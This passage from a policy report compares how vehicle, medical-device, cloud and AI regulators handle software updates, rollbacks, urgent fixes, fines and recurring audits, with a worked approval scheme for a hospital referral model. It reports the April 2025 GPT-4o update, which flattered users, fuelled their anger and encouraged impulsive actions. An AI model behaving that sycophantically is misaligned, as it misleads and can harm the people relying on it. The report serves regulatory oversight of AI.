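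A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that more than 98% of affected users had installed the new version, 2.7.1. But on 9 August Tandem warned that this version might still be draining batteries, and on 20 August it released version 2.8.2 to fix the problem. So for months the recall looked almost complete even though the fault had not been fully fixed. A regulator should require the provider to test the corrected version for the original fault, and to keep counting new reports of it after users have installed the correction.

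### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI can replace a model for all its users without asking them to install anything. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

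According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use of the model for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy.

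The company's tests before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- The standard evaluations generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

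OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, add tests for sycophancy and allow behaviour problems to block a release.

If the earlier GPT-4o had been an approved version, a hash comparison would have revealed the mismatch on the first day. A regulator that then repeated OpenAI's tests to classify the change would probably have called it harmless. This is a strong reason to make a provider reverse any significant undeclared change, even if the regulator has not proved that it is dangerous.

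The emergency prompt also changed the system. If the system had a release record like the referral model's, the prompt would have caused a second mismatch, so a regulator needs a way to authorise temporary measures as well as permanent corrections.

### When the old version is safe to restore

A provider can safely return to an earlier version if it has kept a complete copy, the approval is still valid, and the old version still works with current chips, databases and suppliers. It must also confirm that nobody has since found a serious fault in that version. UN Regulation No. 156 requires cars to be able to return to their previous software, or enter a safe state, when an update fails or stops halfway. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but then causes problems.

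Restoring a version with a known security flaw may replace one danger with another. Suppose the July update of the referral model fixes a flaw in the serving software that could let outsiders read patients' letters, but also adds a new prompt that makes the model miss urgent cases. Going back to the June version would restore the good prompt but also bring back the security flaw.

The provider should instead combine the June prompt with the July serving software. Nobody has approved that combination, so the provider should first run it on the 2,000 reference letters and have doctors check any answers that differ from those of the approved version. The provider can combine the two only if the release record lists the components separately. It could have avoided the problem by releasing the security patch on its own.

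If the flaw is in the old weights, the provider cannot separate it from the rest of the model. The provider could add a filter against the known attack, accept requests only from the hospitals' own networks, or suspend the service while staff sort letters by hand. Because anyone can try to exploit a public flaw, it calls for more caution than one known only to the provider.

If the hospitals' computers accept only builds that the regulator has signed, the regulator should keep at least one safe older version on its list. Otherwise the computers could refuse the build that the provider needs to restore.

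### Urgent fixes

The table sets out how a fix can go out before full review under each regime.

| Regime | Before release | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU vehicles | The manufacturer must correct faults immediately, but has no special fast route for a fix that needs new approval tests | It reports the fault and the measures to the approval authority at once |
| US vehicles | The manufacturer can release a fix without approval | It files a defect report within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, then reports progress every quarter |
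| US medical devices | The manufacturer can start a correction before the FDA has reviewed its recall plan | It reports within ten working days if the correction reduces a risk to health |
| EU medical devices | The manufacturer can act before reporting if the danger requires it | It reports to the authorities and sends users a safety notice without delay |
| High-risk AI in the EU (duties not yet in force) | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately | It informs its customers and, if there is a risk, the authorities |

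The usual rules on changes still apply to a repair made during a device recall, so the manufacturer may need a new 510(k) for it.

The EU AI Act leaves a gap for urgent corrections. A provider must correct a non-compliant system immediately, but a correction that is a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow a system onto the market for a limited period before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. It was not designed for urgent repairs to a system already in service.

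A fast route tempts providers to call ordinary updates urgent. For example, a provider could add a new prompt and a numerical format that needs less computation to a security patch, and release all three without review. To prevent this, the regulator could limit urgent releases to the repair itself, require same-day notice, and have each authorisation expire after, say, 14 days unless the provider submits full test results. The regulator should also count each provider's urgent releases. If a provider calls 12 of its 26 updates in a year urgent, it is either misusing the route or releasing too many faults, and an inspector should visit in either case.

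Conversely, a manufacturer may be tempted to present a safety repair as an ordinary improvement to avoid the publicity and paperwork of a recall. The FDA does not require a report on changes that improve a device without reducing a risk to health, so whether a change is reported depends largely on how the manufacturer describes it. NHTSA's questions about the updates that Tesla left out of its recall concerned the same distinction between repairs and improvements. Punishing every urgent fix would encourage providers to disguise their repairs, so regulators should reserve penalties for false descriptions and repeated carelessness.

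### Whether the sanctions exceed the gain

| Regime | Main sanctions |
| --- | --- |
| EU vehicles | National penalties, or a Commission fine of up to €30,000 per vehicle; withdrawal of the approval |
| US vehicles | For failing to answer NHTSA, up to $27,168 per violation per day and $135.8 million for a related series (2024 amounts) |
| US medical devices | Civil penalties of up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation; seizure, court orders and prosecution |
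| EU medical devices | Penalties set by each member state; loss of the certificate |
| High-risk AI in the EU (not yet in force) | For breaches of a provider's duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; for small companies, whichever is lower |
| General-purpose models in the EU | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Frontier models in California | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |

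A fine deters a company only if the amount multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain. The EU's maximum fine for cars is €30,000 per car. If a manufacturer saves €300 per car by leaving out a part, that fine makes the saving unprofitable even if the authorities catch only one such case in 50. The Commission cannot add its fine to a national penalty for the same infringement, but court settlements can also be large. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion over about 475,000 American diesel cars, or roughly $31,000 per car.

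The maximum fines for AI are less convincing as a deterrent. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €1 billion spends €400 million a year on computing, and an undisclosed switch to a less precise numerical format cuts that by a quarter, saving €100 million a year. The maximum fine is €30 million. Even if the regulator is certain to find the change eventually, the provider profits once the change has lasted about 110 days. If the chance of a fine is only one in two, the provider profits on average after about 55 days.

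Faster detection therefore strengthens the deterrent without any change in the law. A regulator with the power to do so could also recover the gain and impose a fine on top. To deter a breach, the fine would then have to exceed the gain if the chance of detection were one in two, or four times the gain if it were one in five.

If a product needs approval, losing it may cost the provider far more than a fine. But the regulator may hesitate to withdraw approval from a service that hospitals rely on, and the provider will know this. A more credible threat is to take away the provider's permission to make planned changes without a new submission, so that every later update has to wait for review.

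Most chatbots have no approved version, so replacing one without announcing it is not in itself an offence under the EU AI Act or SB 53. A fine would require some other breach, such as giving the Commission incorrect information or failing to publish a required report.

When EU authorities set a fine for a vehicle maker, they must consider its good faith, its cooperation, how long the infringement lasted and whether it had happened before. An AI regulator should consider the same factors and reduce fines substantially for prompt reporting. Otherwise a provider that discovers its own undeclared change may do better by reversing it quietly and hoping nobody noticed.

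## Combining the checks for a frequently updated AI system

Each check misses some failures, so a regulator needs several. The table compares the checks for vehicles and medical devices with those that exist for hosted AI.

| | Vehicles in the EU | Medical devices | Hosted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must match | Each vehicle must match the approved type | The device must match the version that the FDA authorised or the notified body certified | Most services have no approved version; a release record could define one |
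| Who checks | Approval and market surveillance authorities | FDA inspectors in the US, notified bodies in the EU | Mainly researchers and customers |
| How often | Production: normally at least every 3 years. Market tests: one a year per 40,000 new registrations | EU: every year, plus an unannounced visit at least every 5 years. US: no fixed interval | No routine official check; researchers have tested hourly and daily |
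| How updates are handled | The authority chooses between a revision, an extension and a new approval | Significant changes need review unless an authorised plan covers them | The provider decides |
| Field evidence | No vehicle failed the JRC's standard emissions tests in 2023; one failed on durability | One study found 182 recall events involving 60 of 950 AI devices | Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in 2025 |
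| Typical failure | Approved software performs worse on the road than in the test | Accuracy falls with new patients, or an update introduces a fault | A prompt, numerical format or route changes without notice |

### Which assumptions carry over

A test of a hosted model in March is weak evidence about the model in April, because it can change for every customer within minutes. Emissions testers, by contrast, can pass a whole family of cars after testing three, because the manufacturer built them alike and they change slowly.

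Limits are also harder to define for AI systems than for car emissions. Under Euro 6, a diesel car may emit up to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory test, and two competent laboratories will usually agree on whether a car meets this limit. The referral model's limit of 1% dangerous errors depends on doctors' judgement, and no single limit would suit a general chatbot.

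Central hosting makes other tasks easier because a single release record or rollback can cover every user. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, whereas Tesla's recall was still incomplete after two years. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company also withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. But a faulty update can also reach everyone at once, so a provider should try each update on a few customers first.

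### Updates arrive faster than reviews end

ChatGPT's "Instant" model, which answers without long reasoning, changed four times in early 2026, or once every 18 days on average. OpenAI altered its system prompt on 22 January and updated the model on 10 February, 3 March and 16 March. Across the whole product, changes were more frequent the previous autumn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list six dates between 22 September and 26 October on which the company introduced or updated a model, or about one a week, though no single part of ChatGPT received all of these changes.

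Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, redeployed it on 1 July with the same weights and a new safety filter, and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* and Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026). Anthropic also changes the system prompt in its apps from time to time, and its *System prompts* page says these changes do not apply to the API. The number of updates listed in published notes is only a minimum, because the notes leave out unannounced ones.

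FDA reviews of medical devices take months. The agency aims to decide 95% of 510(k) submissions within 90 days, not counting the time manufacturers take to answer its questions. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) shows that the agency met this target for submissions received in the 2025 fiscal year, with an average of 76 days, or 141 days including the manufacturers' time. MedTech Dive (2026) reports an average of about 156 days for clearances in the first half of 2026 and nearly 599 days for premarket approvals, though a few very slow cases raised the average for approvals.

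Suppose a review takes 90 days and the provider has an update ready every 14 days. Six more updates will be waiting when the review ends, or eleven if the review takes 156 days. A regulator that reviewed every update separately for 90 days would have six or seven reviews open at any time, and users would always get updates about three months late. If it reviewed only one version at a time, it could complete about four reviews a year, each covering roughly six updates, and it would struggle to tell which update had caused a problem.

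OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026. If the model had needed a 510(k) and OpenAI had applied that day, an average review would have ended on 12 December. OpenAI replaced the July version in ChatGPT on 6 August, four months before that review would have ended. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that republishes the company's announcements.

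### A precedent from cloud computing

The US government has already faced this problem with cloud services. Its FedRAMP programme certifies that these services are secure enough for federal agencies, and it used to require permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers could notify agencies instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes as follows:

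- Routine changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes need notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes them. One example is adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services.
- Transformative changes, such as replacing a critical supplier, need notice 30 business days before they start and again 10 business days before, with further reports afterwards.
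- A change to the service's certification class needs a new assessment.

The provider sorts the changes and must keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. FedRAMP can make a provider under a corrective action plan delay changes or seek approval again. An AI regulator could use the same threat to discourage careless sorting.

These rules protect data but are a poor guide to the quality of answers. A provider could add a model that gives worse medical advice and report the change two weeks later. FedRAMP also lists tuning "performance configurations" as routine, and a provider might argue that this includes lowering a model's reasoning effort. For a medical product, the regulator would need to add performance tests.

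### A full scheme for 26 updates a year

Suppose the referral model serves 20 hospitals, each sending 5,000 letters a month, and its provider prepares an update every two weeks. All the numbers in this scheme are illustrative.

| Route | Updates a year | Examples | Wait before release | Regulator's staff time per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the agreed plan | 18 | Security patches; retraining on recent letters by the agreed method | None after passing the plan's tests | Half a day |
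| Notice and retesting | 6 | 4-bit weights; a new translation supplier; a rewritten prompt | 14 days | 5 days |
| New approval | 2 | A different underlying model; recommending treatment | 90 days | 40 days |

The regulator spends 9 staff days on planned changes, 30 on notified changes and 80 on new approvals, a total of 119. Fully reviewing all 26 updates would take 1,040 staff days.

For a planned change, the provider runs the tests fixed in the plan, compares the results with both the approved version and the previous one, and submits an amended release record. The regulator signs the record the same day if the change is within the plan. The provider then releases the new version to two hospitals for three days, where it handles about 1,000 letters, before releasing it to the others. If the new version makes dangerous errors in 5% of letters instead of 1%, starting with two hospitals limits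 the extra dangerous errors to about 13 a day instead of 130.

The regulator uses one sealed batch of 1,000 letters for each of the six notified changes. Eight batches remained after the original approval, which leaves two for unannounced retests. Two doctors each spend three minutes on every letter, so the eight batches take 800 hours of doctors' time. The new approvals need separate letters.

While a new approval is pending, the hospitals keep the old version and the provider keeps patching it. About four planned changes will arrive in those 90 days. The provider must also add any relevant patches to the new version, or the hospitals could lose security fixes they already had. It must then repeat the plan's tests before releasing the new version.

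Several identity checks run alongside this process:

| When | Check | Response to a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At every connection | The hospital's computer checks the server's attestation statement against the signed release records | It refuses the server |
| Daily | The regulator collects statements from every server and runs a black-box test through ordinary customer accounts | It repeats the black-box test the next day, or asks at once about a wrong statement |
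| Monthly | The regulator recomputes 165 answers drawn from the hospitals' records and compares the deployment log with the records it has signed | It has the provider preserve the version concerned and explain the difference |
| Yearly | An inspector arrives unannounced, hashes the files on the servers and reviews past updates | The regulator can suspend the right to make planned changes |

The regulator needs new reference answers for the black-box test before each release. If it sets the false alarm rate of the daily test at 1% and acts only after failures on two consecutive days, it will act against an unchanged service about once in 27 years, provided that the two results are independent and the reference answers are correct.

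The monthly check provides some protection if the provider forges attestation statements. If an unapproved build answered every letter for half a day, and recomputation could identify 90% of its answers, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one identifiable answer. A service of this size needs few servers and makes only 18 planned changes a year, so the inspector can examine all of them during the yearly visit.

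The two unannounced retests and continuous reports from hospitals cover what identity checks miss. The approval expires after a year unless the provider has supplied the monitoring results it promised.

Whether the scheme is workable depends heavily on how many updates the plan covers. If the plan covered only ten updates, while ten more needed notice and six needed new approval, the regulator's work would rise to 295 staff days. The ten notified changes would need more sealed batches than the regulator has. Six 90-day reviews add up to 540 days, so some would have to overlap. This kind of approval therefore suits a provider that changes its underlying model every two months poorly, unless the provider keeps a version for hospitals that changes less often.

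### A model inside a device

If the model runs inside a hospital scanner, the regulator can rely on the same kind of built-in hash check that Nevada requires for slot machines. Daily black-box tests add little, because nobody can reroute the scanner's requests to another model.

Updates are slower to reach users. If 98.8% of 4,000 scanners were updated within two years, the rate Tesla achieved, 48 would still have the old software. The regulator therefore needs a count of the scanners running each version and a date after which an unsafe version must stop working. If the manufacturer updates the scanner twice a year, the regulator could review both updates in full, and a plan for routine changes would save little work.

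### An open-weight model run by others

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can hash them or keep a working copy for black-box tests. But each company that hosts the model chooses its own numerical format, prompt and filters. Most of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found affected models with published weights.

The regulator should therefore approve each host's service. If nine companies host the referral model, their records can share the entries for the original weights and tokeniser, but each needs its own entries for everything else. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored seven hosting companies on public disclosure. Six met three of the four criteria, and the main gaps were in disclosing changes to the numerical format and to the original model.

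A hospital that runs the model's weights on its own computers decides when they change, and Facchini argues that a conventional audit works in that case. But the hospital also takes over the provider's duty to keep the record and report changes, and a small hospital may lack the staff to do this. The regulator also loses the option of a central rollback, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

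### A product built on another company's model

A product may depend on a model that the product's provider does not control. Facchini compared the notice that model companies promise before retiring a model with the notice they actually gave.

| Company | Notice stated in its documentation | Notice given in one case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 months for most generally available models | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
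| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for a version of Mistral Large |
| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models studied |
| Together AI, a host | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its dated GPT-4.1 model on 14 January, 92 days later. If a device maker that depended on that model applied for clearance of a replacement on the day of the announcement, and the review took the average 156 days, its product would be without an authorised model for 64 days. This estimate doesn't include any time to build or test the replacement.

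A redirect can be worse than a shutdown because the product keeps working. On 8 October Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed the change in its changelog, but according to Facchini the model's responses did not indicate it. A device maker that missed the notice would have put a different model into service without knowing it.

None of the standard contracts in the study guarantees a stable model, though large customers may negotiate better terms. A regulator could make approval conditional on a contract that fixes the model version, forbids redirects and requires a notice period longer than a normal review. For the referral product, six months' notice would just cover an average 510(k) review. If no supplier will agree, the provider should get a second model approved in advance or use a model whose weights it can hold.

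### Audits that continue or expire

An audit result can outlast the version it describes. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and employers can rely on the result for up to a year. Facchini tested whether language models are stable enough for that, using investment decisions rather than hiring. The models assessed start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. After a year, the same dated version of GPT-4.1 showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth.

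The study ran each model only once per date, so it does not show how much results normally vary between runs. Another run of GPT-4.1 five weeks later showed little change, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the cause remains unknown.

A new model can also shift a bias to an outcome that the old test does not measure. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's earlier model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more on average, and its successor only €9,403 more. But the gap in the chance of getting any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who compared only the average amounts again would have reported an improvement. Retests after a major update should therefore include some new measurements.

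Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or redirect, or when a technical identifier changes, and wants every response labelled with the version that produced it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and proposes live certification. Each certificate would specify the model version, safety settings and means of access it covers, and the changes that require re-evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would be downgraded until auditors had completed a review. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as company governance, once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happened, and monitor the live service automatically.

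*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that experts do not yet agree on how large a change should trigger recertification. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger: a change in capability, a drift in behaviour, or a change to a component. The component trigger would cover an edit to Grok's prompt, and it is the easiest to enforce because the regulator can compare records without waiting for a test result. A behaviour trigger would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy only if somebody had been measuring sycophancy.

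*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly combines reviews at fixed intervals, continuous monitoring, scheduled attempts to break the system and reassessment after particular events. Its suggested intervals are illustrative defaults without empirical support, so a regulator would have to set its own and adjust them with experience.

### Cost, secrecy and security fixes

Providers can object to the cost of continuing audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of a leading AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that an audit requiring continuous access costs several million dollars a year. At $300,000 each, limited audits of 26 updates would cost $7.8 million. Sorting the updates avoids most of that expense, and automation could reduce it further. A small provider of a medical product may still struggle to pay for 800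 hours of doctors' time. If the product only assigns priorities to letters, doctors could agree beforehand on the correct priority for each letter, and the regulator could use the same letters to test competing products. If five providers split the cost, each would pay for 160 hours.

Secrecy is also a reasonable concern, since auditors with deep access could leak weights or security details. To reduce this risk, they can work on the provider's premises, use monitored computers or run tests inside protected hardware. Anthropic and AISI have tried testing inside protected hardware with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that were not in service. But secrecy does not justify preventing tests through the ordinary service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model providers had terms of use that restricted benchmarking or could discourage outside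 evaluation, and they propose legal protection for testing in the public interest.

The most serious objection is that approval could delay security fixes. FedRAMP does not require notice of routine patches, and it lets providers make emergency changes first and complete the paperwork and assessment afterward. The referral scheme likewise has no waiting period for planned patches. Without such exceptions, a provider might maintain a separate version for regulated customers and update it less often. FedRAMP said the old permission rule had been one of the largest incentives for cloud companies to create government-specific versions of their services.
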